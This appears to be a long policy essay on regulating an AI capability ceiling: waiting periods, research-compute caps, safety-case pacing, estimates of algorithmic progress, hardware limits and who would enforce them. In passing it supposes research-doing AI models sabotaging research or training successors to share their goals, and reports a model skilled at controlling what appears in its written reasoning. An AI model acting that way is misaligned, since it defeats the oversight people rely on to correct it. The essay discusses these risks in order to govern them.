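These findings weaken one of the inability arguments that still held in September. Anthropic claimed that Mythos 5.1 could not automate AI research, partly on the grounds that the company had not seen AI cause a sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration, a doubling plausibly caused by AI. Cotra, who has not seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted, thinks the company has already crossed that threshold.

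Many people who want a ceiling on AI capability would first cap the ability to do AI research, because it brings all the other abilities closer. A model that is better at research helps produce its successor sooner, and the successor may be better still. Cotra calculates that extending the trend would lead to superintelligence within a year. AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, adds that models doing research could sabotage it or train the next model to share their goals.

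The process might also stall. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses the objection that testing new algorithms takes so much computing power that beyond some point more AI researchers would not help without more chips. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. If computing power turns out to be the bottleneck, restricting it would be a strong way for a regulator to slow research.

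### Requiring a person's approval

The simplest autonomy limit forbids AI from improving or copying itself without a person's approval. ControlAI's brief goes further and would ban AI that improves other AI. Taken literally, this ban would stop a lot of routine work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to make the calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code that filters data. At the other, a model builds its successor, which builds its own successor, without any human intervention or understanding. Amodei thinks that AI cannot yet do this but may be able to soon, and that no company should let it.

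A ban on self-copying also needs a careful definition, because developers routinely run many copies of a model and agents start other agents to help them. A workable rule might let agents start copies on approved computers, as long as a log records which agent started which job.

Another rule could make agents stop for approval after a set amount of work. It would be better to measure that by how long the work would take a person, as in METR's time horizon, than by running time, since an agent that works ten times as fast as a person can finish a 40-hour week's work in four hours. Companies could still get around the limit by dividing a long project into hundreds of short jobs and having someone approve each one without reading it.

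Approval would be a stronger check if the person had to understand the work first, but this would take time. Suppose checking a piece of work takes a tenth as long as doing it without AI. A researcher who uses AI to get 12 weeks' work done each week would then need 1.2 weeks to check it all, and could not keep up even by doing nothing else. Strictly requiring people to understand the work would slow research considerably, and companies would be tempted to have AI do the checking.

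### Waiting periods

Amodei wants the law to include a waiting period, along with risk assessments, outside testing and other measures. After finishing a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, as an experiment, for each of its models that advances the frontier.

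In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers a wait of 14 days per generation of Claude hopelessly short. If six more generations separate us from an AI that nobody can stop, the waits add up to 84 days. Häggström also objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait unless competitors do the same.

The figure of 84 days overstates the delay, as Häggström acknowledges, because it assumes that nothing improves during the waits. Researchers would keep working with the previous model. If each new model makes research 25% faster than the last, researchers get as much done in 14 days with the old model as in 11.2 days with the new one. Each wait then delays the developer by 2.8 days, and six waits add up to about 17 days.

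*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) gives the most detailed design. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights, and a waiting period would start that day. During the wait, the developer could use that version only for safety testing, which is stricter than Amodei's ban on capability research. The wait would initially last 10 days and might rise to 90, partly because problems with large groups of agents or very long tasks take longer to find. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named version early to deal with a specific incident.

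A developer might try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small to count as significant. But annawang's rule compares each new model with the last one that completed its wait, so small steps add up until they trigger a new wait. A developer that wrongly told the auditor its model was exempt would face a penalty.

Other loopholes are harder to close. The developer may keep training the model during the wait, so it could have a much stronger version ready when the wait ends. A commenter on AI Futures Project's earlier proposal for a nine-month lag doubted that anyone could say exactly when training ends, and worried that capabilities would build up without real-world feedback on whether the models were aligned. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that a company could also run the restricted model on hidden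 computers. It could instead use a competitor's model, or release its own to the public, have an outside user do the research with it, and bring the results back in.

A freeze would instead set a fixed ceiling. As elifland and romeo define it on the forum LessWrong, a regulator chooses a capability level, and developers may not use any model above it for AI research. Their *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026) treats a lag similarly, except that the permitted level rises as newer models become old enough to use.

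### How much delay a wait would bring

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate the effects of three measures.

| Measure | Estimated median delay |
|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
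| Waiting period of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run, while research continues | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

Delaying a pretraining run achieves so little because the run, when it starts, benefits from every better algorithm researchers found in the meantime. Lifland calls this accumulated progress a "software overhang" and warns that it could cause a sudden jump in capability. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is probably slightly too low.

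The figures for the longer wait assume it starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would probably achieve less. Lifland also stresses that the delays are medians of wide distributions.

The forecasts depend heavily on how quickly AI acquires research taste, the judgment needed to choose good experiments. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted AI Futures Project's model to separate two parts of this judgment. One is predicting which small experiments will still work at a larger scale, which AI can practice because results come quickly. The other is knowing whether a better test score reflects anything of real value. In AI Futures Project's model, research taste improves by three standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace. When ronbodkin reduced this to half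 a standard deviation for the second part alone, the forecast date for automating nearly all expert work moved from June 2027 to February 2029.

That 20-month shift is far longer than any delay in the table. If ronbodkin is right, new models would also speed up research less, so keeping them out of research for 60 days would make less difference. The estimates are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting how many weeks each would gain.

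### Capping research compute

AI Futures Project prefers a limit on the computing power that companies devote to making AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, illustrate it with a company that cuts capabilities research from 64% of its computing power to 19%, while increasing the share for serving customers from 19% to 51% and for other research from 4% to 11%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, the period when AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They doubt that a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to put a more lasting policy in place.

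A cap on computing power slows every kind of research, whichever model does it, because both human and AI researchers need it to test their ideas, and AI researchers also need it to run. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) presents a model in which halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of AI time horizons. But the model rules out by assumption that AI could keep accelerating through better software alone, which is the outcome a cap is most needed to prevent.

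A percentage cap loosens as a company buys more chips. Suppose the company in the example accepts a 15% cap and its total computing power grows by 180% a year, the rate in ronbodkin's model. After about 17 months, it would have as much computing power for capabilities research as it had before the cap. After two years, the 15% would exceed its total computing power at the start. A cap based on the amount used in a particular year would not loosen as the company grew.

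In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) questions whether cutting capabilities research is necessary. In Gan's economic model, a company can take computing power for safety research from its customers rather than from capabilities research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, doing this early reduces it to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research. But the regulator in this model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so the result is weak evidence about a cap that would hold development back for years. A 51% chance of catastrophe would also be far too high for any safety case.

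The cap's main weakness is that companies could relabel research as something else. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) wants a company that pauses capabilities research to define the pause around its own teams and move researchers to alignment and product work. This would make a pause easier to start, but product work can also improve models. A team that teaches a model to manage spreadsheets for customers might develop training methods that make it a better agent at everything. If that team counted as product staff, a company could comply with the cap and continue much of its research.

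Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. They would also count computing power used to serve customers if the company later trained on the results. They admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely and that many cases are borderline. On the proposal's website, they list misclassified research and the use of outside computing power among the evasions that worry them most, though both can happen without any intent to deceive.

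To make relabelling harder, each company would publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as unrelated to capabilities. The projects would be chosen at random, with a higher chance of selection for those that use more computing power. If capabilities research secretly took up 5% of this category, a sample of 30 would include some of it 79% of the time (1 − 0.95³⁰). Readers would still have to recognize that research from its description.

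elifland and romeo think research-compute caps are about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. A cap slows research immediately, while a lag or freeze has more lasting benefits. They were responding to the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, who would rather block companies from using new models internally, mainly on the basis of risk assessments.

### The case against pacing by safety case

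Caps and waiting periods apply whether or not anyone has shown that a particular model is dangerous. Amodei prefers instead to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. A common version of this idea, safety-case-based pacing, requires a company to convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control before deploying it. If the auditors are unconvinced, the company must stop development until it has addressed their concerns. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against this approach on behalf of AI Futures Project. The objections are relevant to a ceiling based on inability arguments, which is a strict form of the same approach.

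Westover first imagines a magic box that can determine whether deploying a model would directly cause harm. Even with such a box, Westover thinks it would be a mistake to wait for its warning. A company close to building a dangerous model already has algorithms worth stealing, and current security might not stop a state from taking them. Development may also be hard to stop quickly once the danger is near.

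Waiting would make international cooperation harder too. Other countries have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, whereas slowing down now is more convincing because it requires a sacrifice. A sudden pause might leave too little time to negotiate. The rule could also encourage companies to keep models private and avoid tests in which the models might misbehave, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

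Without the magic box, auditors would have to rely on poor evidence. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Assessments may fail to find strong evidence of risk even when the risk is high, and companies will face great pressure to continue. Westover expects dangerous development to continue with official approval.

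Westover considers two of the objections less serious. One is that vague standards would let auditors favor some companies over others. The other is that if safety cases proved too hard to make, a pause could last so long that an adversary built powerful AI first or the public missed out on the benefits.

As a stopgap, Westover would have the US government impose limits that do not require judging a model's safety. The government could keep models out of AI research for six months, or exclude all models made after January 2026. It could restrict computing power for AI research to 10% of what companies were using at the end of 2026, or to zero. Companies would use the time to improve security and alignment, researchers would develop better ways to assess risk, and governments would try to negotiate an international ban. If the negotiations failed, Westover would have the US sabotage Chinese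 AI development to gain more time for safety work.

An inability ceiling avoids part of this criticism because nobody has to show that a dangerous model is safe. If the evidence is unclear, the developer has failed to make its case and must stop. In practice, people may apply the rule less strictly. Kinniment and colleagues report that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, and METR had to judge Mythos 5 without an upper limit from its tests. Westover's worry about pressure and loose judgment applies to such decisions.

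Setting the ceiling well below the dangerous level would also partly address concerns about stopping too late and about stolen models. But it would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms that a thief could use, which is one reason Stein-Perlman would rather limit the research itself.

The best reply to Westover is that fixed limits do not determine where companies should stop. Under a six-month lag or a 10% cap, companies would still reach dangerous capabilities eventually. If they had no computing power for research, they would stop, but someone would then have to decide when to let them resume, and would need evidence that going further was safe. AI Futures Project itself described a well-run limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, as its best guess at the ideal system. Such a limit would reward companies for choosing safer algorithms even if they were ten times less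 efficient. Westover also wants governments to take risk assessments into account in the long run, so the disagreement is mainly about what to do while those assessments are poor.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pausing too early may use up the available delay before safety work is most productive. An early pause also prevents people from learning when that time will be. The essay recommends caps that regulators can tighten or relax as they learn more. Its argument is stronger against a complete halt than against a cap on research compute, which regulators can adjust.

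The ban on using models made after January 2026 for AI research comes closest to combining a fixed limit with an inability ceiling. Developers have had almost a year to learn what the permitted models can and cannot do, and those models did not fully automate AI research in that time. Customers could keep using newer models for everything else. The ceiling would still rise slowly, because researchers could write better software around the permitted models and run more copies of them.

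## Setting a safety margin and keeping it as algorithms improve

A fixed ceiling tends to permit more capable models over time, because developers learn to do more with the same resources. A regulator can allow for this by setting the ceiling below the dangerous-capability threshold, the level of ability at which a model could materially help cause a catastrophe. The gap between the two is the safety margin. How long it lasts depends on what the ceiling limits and how quickly algorithms improve.

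### Effective compute

Suppose a better training method cuts the compute needed for a capability from 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to 3 × 10²⁴, a threefold gain. Researchers multiply a model's actual training compute by this gain to get its effective compute. Two models with equal effective compute should therefore be about equally capable, even if they were trained years apart. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an Epoch AI essay by Anson Ho, defines effective compute this way and counts gains from better data as well as better algorithms.

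If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, after t years a limit of C FLOP allows models that would have needed C × gᵗ FLOP at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant, the regulator must lower the limit to C / gᵗ. With g = 3, a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP must fall to 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁴ after two. If the regulator left it at 10²⁵, after two years it would allow models that originally needed 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

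By the same arithmetic, if the limit starts at a tenth of the compute that a dangerous model needs, the margin runs out when gᵗ reaches 10, which takes log 10 / log g years. For g = 3, that is about 25 months.

### How fast algorithms improve

For some time the usual figure for g was 3. Ho, Besiroglu and others estimated it in 2024 by fitting a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, a period in which training became roughly 22,000 times as efficient. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64. Their model assumed that all developers had equally good algorithms at any given time. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could have exaggerated the growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

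Later estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year. It uses the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and measures how much capability rises with compute alone by comparing Llama models that Meta trained in the same way at different sizes. It attributes the rest of the improvement in frontier models to better algorithms and data. The estimate depends heavily on which Llama family is used, with Llama 2 giving a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 a factor of 20.

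Aaron Scher took a simpler approach in 2025, measuring how quickly training compute fell across models of similar ability. Scher's overall estimate is 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. Anson Ho's own best guess, which includes post-training, is 10.

Experiments give lower figures. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with old and new methods for *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. To reach a modest level of accuracy, an LSTM, an older type of neural network, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer, the design behind today's language models. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, which they take as typical of notable models in 2023, and could account for an average efficiency gain of 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale,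 88% of that gain came from two changes, the move to transformers and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its amount of training data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with combinations of published training methods and datasets from each year between 2019 and 2025, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per model. Training became 12 times as efficient from better data and 3.7 times as efficient from better methods. Together, these gains increased efficiency by a factor of 1.57 a year.

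| Estimate | Method | g (range) | 10²⁵ FLOP limit after two years | Life of a tenfold margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small experiments | 1.57 (1.49 to 1.65) | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated | 2.1 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 37 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and others | Statistical model | 3 (1.5 to 64) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 25 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Statistical model of benchmark scores | 6 (1 to 50) | 2.8 × 10²³ | 15 months |
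| Anson Ho | Judgment from several studies | 10 (2 to 50) | 1.0 × 10²³ | 12 months |
| Scher | Trends among similar models | 20 (2 to 200) | 2.5 × 10²² | 9 months |

The experiments probably understate progress at the frontier. They leave out reinforcement learning, and Patel and Han note that some methods help only at scales they could not afford to test. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude, so their figure for large models is uncertain.

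If they are right that the biggest gains appear only at large scale, a compute limit would also slow algorithmic progress. Developers would not get the full benefit of their best ideas. They might not even recognize them, because such ideas can look unimpressive in small tests. The margin would then last longer than the higher estimates imply. But Ho points out that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, probably mainly because of better data, so a limit would not stop progress.

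Most of these estimates also predate AI's recent contribution to research. Ajeya Cotra calculates from METR's findings that algorithms at Anthropic may be improving two to three times as fast as before. A g of 3 would then become 9 to 27, and a tenfold margin would last 8 to 13 months instead of 25.

### How long a ten-point margin lasts

A limit on pretraining loss still lets developers make models more capable through post-training, and in November 2026 Ivanov measured how quickly they do so. The study covers 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov calculated each base model's loss on text newer than any of the models' training data, then fitted a linear formula that predicts the finished model's ECI score from that loss and the finished model's release date.

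At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. The rise at a fixed loss was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on web pages, code or other text.

Ten ECI points is half the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. If a regulator set a loss limit so that the best permitted models were ten points below the dangerous level, the margin would last about 17 months at 6.9 points a year. The ends of Ivanov's interval give 13 and 25 months. Without a limit, ten points would last nine months at the pace of the open-weight frontier.

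We can do a similar calculation for a limit on training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that with compute held fixed, capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year (range 0.1 to 0.5) on their original scale. Ten ECI points are about 0.42 of those units, so the margin would again last around 17 months, though anything from 10 months to four years is plausible. The close match is probably a coincidence, because the studies cover different models and a compute limit lets developers improve pretraining as well.

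Ivanov doubts that the result would necessarily carry over to closed models under a cap. Developers under a cap would probably put more effort into post-training, as Kaplan expects, and scores might then rise faster. OpenAI's scores have already risen quickly this way without a cap. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, but o3 came out only 11 months later and Epoch AI scores it 18 points higher. At that rate, a ten-point margin would last six months. The introduction of reasoning was an unusually large advance, but a regulator cannot assume there won't be another.

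A cap on everyone could also slow the models in Ivanov's sample, because their developers would eventually have fewer stronger closed models to copy.

The margin also has to cover measurement error. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5 extends about three points to either side of its score of 162. Suppose a regulator needs six months to notice an improvement and tighten the limit, and plans for scores to rise as fast as they did between GPT-4o and o3. It would need a margin of thirteen points, ten for the improvement and three for the error. If Fable 5 were the first dangerous model, the ceiling would be about 149, slightly below GPT-5.

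### Longer reasoning, distillation and cheap hardware

Users can get more out of a finished model by giving it more computing power when they run it. According to Epoch AI, early reasoning models did as well on some science and mathematics benchmarks as ordinary models trained with roughly ten times the compute. This alone would have used up a tenfold margin. Scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of reasoning, so each further gain of the same size multiplies the cost. An individual soon runs out of money, but a state or a large company could go much further. Testers should therefore give a model as much computing power as the richest plausible attacker could.

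Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that if longer reasoning can make a permitted model dangerous, governments may have to monitor how people run models as well as how they train them. Monitoring would be easier if only large data centers could supply the computing power that such reasoning needs.

Distillation, which trains a small model on a stronger one's answers, reduces the compute needed to reach an existing capability. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the original model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Since the small model learns from the stronger one, distillation alone is unlikely to produce a model above the ceiling if every existing model is below it. It is a bigger problem if models above the ceiling already exist when it takes effect. If the ceiling were set at the level of early 2025, for example, a developer could use the open-weight models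 of 2026 to train a small model that exceeded the ceiling but stayed within a compute limit.

Distillation also makes models cheaper to run. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* accepts an estimate that the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year, not counting savings from cheaper chips, and attributes most of this decline to distillation.

These improvements soon bring frontier abilities to ordinary hardware. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b matched the ECI score of o1-mini 11 months after o1-mini came out. Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B matched the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro after about a year. At four bits per parameter, its 35 billion parameters take up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a high-end consumer graphics card. The model also scores slightly higher than Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic gave up its inability argument about known biological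 weapons less than 11 months earlier. The Qwen model may be weaker than Opus 4 in biology, but a dangerous ability could spread just as quickly.

Larger open-weight models arrive sooner. Since January 2026, the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Barnett puts the weights of the top open models at around a terabyte. That would fit in the memory of 16 H100 chips, the largest cluster that MIRI's draft treaty would leave unmonitored. So if a developer crossed a dangerous threshold by mistake and competitors remained free to follow, a regulator might have four months before the ability was publicly available and about a year before it ran on a home computer.

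### Lowering the limit on a schedule

The most direct remedy is to write the formula into the rule, so that the compute limit falls by a fixed factor each year. Developers would know years ahead what they could train, and nobody would have to prove that a particular model was dangerous. But developers would have to keep shrinking their training runs, including harmless ones, unless the rule made exceptions.

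The factor g is hard to choose because estimates of it vary widely. Starting from 10²⁵ FLOP, a schedule with g = 2 would lower the limit to 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP after three years. A schedule with g = 50 would lower it to 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in a few hours. Both values of g are within Anson Ho's 80% interval. The first schedule might allow dangerous models, and the second would ban small academic experiments.

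Progress also comes in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, cites an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years' progress at the usual rate. The draft therefore sets no fixed schedule for changing its limits. In an emergency, the head of its technical body could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both the United States and China approved it.

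### Retesting

A regulator could instead measure progress and adjust the limit to match. Testers would regularly apply the best available methods to models at the limit and check how close the results came to the dangerous level. Under the MIRI draft, evaluations of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would track progress in a similar way.

Retesting avoids the need to guess g years ahead, but it requires skilled testers and a lot of computing power. Developers would also find it harder to plan, since the limit might fall after they had paid for a training run.

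Small changes are hard to detect. At Ivanov's rate, scores at a fixed loss rise by about 1.7 points every three months, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's score, so testers would need to look for a trend across many models. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried this on simulated data and could usually detect a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months. But the method also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations without one. A regulator that tightened the limit after every alarm would often do so when progress had not sped up.

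Missing a real acceleration could be worse. Epoch AI found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024. A margin that would have lasted two years at the old rate would last about 13 months at the new one. Retesting also can't detect a dangerous combination of model and method until it exists. If the model's weights are already public by then, lowering the limit for future models will not remove the combination.

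### Restricting algorithmic research

Governments could also try to prevent the discoveries that weaken the ceiling. The MIRI draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also restrict research on better AI chips and on methods for training a model across many scattered sites. Countries could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited research, but work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal.

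The drafters concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary because better algorithms would otherwise keep raising capability until even home computers became dangerous. Barnett likewise expects that governments would need some restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

Enforcement might be feasible because the field is small. The drafters estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organizations. This would give governments considerable power over researchers, and the drafters acknowledge that authoritarian leaders could abuse parts of the system.

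Deciding what to ban would also be hard. Patel and Han's results suggest that most of the efficiency gains available to small developers come from data, so a ban covering only algorithms would miss them. The MIRI draft does count choosing and generating data as methods for creating frontier models. But many people filter and organize text for other purposes, and officials would have to decide when this work became AI research.

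A ban could fail if researchers moved to a country outside the agreement or joined a secret government program. The drafters worry most about small efforts, because a few people with ordinary computers might develop a different kind of AI that needs far less computing power. If AI systems can do the research themselves, tracking researchers will achieve much less. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) observes that few governments try to monitor algorithmic research, largely because it is politically and practically difficult.

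A milder rule would let companies do the research but not publish it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 pretraining innovations in Meta's Llama models and DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek had developed only 5 of the 17 in DeepSeek-V3, so it evidently benefited from other people's publications. Secrecy might slow developers who are catching up. But it would not stop a leading company from using its own discoveries to build a dangerous model within the limit, and outsiders would find it harder to tell how much of the margin was left.

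Any restriction on research works better if it starts early. Barnett's *The Closing Window* rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make researchers forget a widely known method.

### Limiting hardware

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so limiting hardware might slow algorithmic progress without anyone having to judge which ideas are dangerous. Barnett found that the limit would have to be very strict. About half the innovations in the catalog would still have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100s, or more total computation than it took to train GPT-2. A quarter needed almost no computation, because they were more efficient ways of doing the same calculations.

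Among innovations that needed substantial computation, the amount used has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, half of these innovations will take at least 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and a looser cap might then be enough to slow research. But the figures cover only published experiments. Counting failed attempts would raise the total, while researchers under a cap would learn to use less computation.

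These results can be reconciled with those of Gundlach and colleagues, who think compute limits could slow progress substantially, because Barnett counts innovations while Gundlach and colleagues measure how much each one contributes. The transformer's inventors used a single machine with eight chips, so even a severe hardware limit would not have stopped them, but it would have stopped anyone from training the huge models in which transformers are most valuable. Hardware limits are therefore better at keeping developers from exploiting good ideas than at keeping them from discovering those ideas. The unused ideas would accumulate, and a developer who later escaped the limit could use them all at once.

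Hardware limits can also make secret training harder. The MIRI draft would require owners of any cluster larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to keep it at a declared site open to monitoring. Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into these centers and use them remotely.

The permitted cluster becomes more dangerous as algorithms improve. Sixteen H100s need at least two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. If a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, this cluster could train one in the same time once algorithms become 100 times as efficient. That improvement would take about four years if efficiency triples every year (g = 3) and two years if it grows tenfold (g = 10). Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows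 1.3-fold a year, so with g = 3 the cost of reaching a given capability falls almost fourfold a year.

Regulators would have to shrink the permitted cluster every year to keep up with better algorithms. The drafters expect that clusters of fewer than 100 chips would already be hard to find, and developers might also combine many small clusters over the internet.

A wide margin and frequent retesting are probably the best choice for a ceiling meant to last a year or two, because they don't require a ban on research or a search for every small cluster. A ceiling meant to last longer needs something that slows algorithmic discoveries. A cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research seems the best place to start, because it would apply to the few developers with the most chips and would not require officials to decide which ideas people may pursue. Prohibiting research would become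 easier to justify if retesting showed that g remained high despite the cap.

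## Who would impose the ceiling, and under what powers

Someone has to set a ceiling, adjust it as algorithms improve, and stop developers who go past it. A company could do this for itself, or several companies could agree on a common limit. A government could use licenses, orders against particular models, or an outright ban.

| Form | Who decides | Whom it binds | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
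| One company's commitment | The company | That company | Bad publicity, unless a law makes the company keep its word |
| Agreement among companies | The companies | Those that sign | Whatever they agree, which so far is nothing |
| License | A regulator, before training starts | Every developer above a set size | Penalties and loss of the license |
| Power to block | A regulator or court, model by model | The developer of the blocked model | Penalties for defying the order |
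| Statutory ban | The legislature | Everyone in its jurisdiction | Civil or criminal penalties |

### One company's commitment

A company can limit itself without waiting for its rivals or for Congress. Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, by at least six weeks according to Landymore (2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). It wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and Amodei says no incident prompted the delay.

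But the company can also change its mind. In *Our principles*, OpenAI promises to be transparent about when, how and why its principles change, which is not a promise to keep them. Anthropic has already revised its capability thresholds and dropped its commitment to stop unilaterally when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. California's SB 53 gives company promises some legal force by requiring large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, but a developer can remove a ceiling by publishing a new framework.

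Amodei thinks self-regulation is not enough because a single company that defects can endanger the public even if all the others are careful (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

### Agreements among companies

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Altman and Brockman propose common "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each limit. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious companies from falling behind, and write that OpenAI's own pause in September came "at a real competitive cost".

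Neither phrase tells a developer whether it may train a particular model. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman did not specify a first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as the essay, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Altman and Brockman come closest to a test when they suggest that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Mythos 5.1 is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, so a strict judge might decide that it already exceeds that threshold. Anthropic could reply that its other monitoring still works, and under this proposal nobody would have the authority to settle the dispute.

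The companies already have one agreement. On September 29, President Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that it asks of companies building frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use.
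- An internal team checks that those controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls again.
- An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this.

The accord does not limit how capable a model can be. A company could train a model that automates all of its research and still comply, as long as it had the four layers in place. The accord creates no new legal requirements either. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

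The agreement's supporters disagree about what comes next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the problem as solved. The text mentions possible future laws, and the companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. They could use those meetings to agree on a common capability ceiling, but it would bind only the companies that signed.

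### Antitrust law

A common ceiling might also be illegal. Antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to hold back what they sell, and an agreement not to build better models would be similar. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

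Executives can support the same policy in public without promising each other anything, so the subscribers may have trouble proving an agreement. A signed agreement on a ceiling would give future plaintiffs much better evidence.

Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for companies to share test methods or report incidents to each other, but they would probably need more protection to agree on a maximum capability. If Congress or a regulator set the limit instead, most of this problem would disappear, because each company would be obeying the law and would not need an agreement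 with its competitors.

### Where state laws stop

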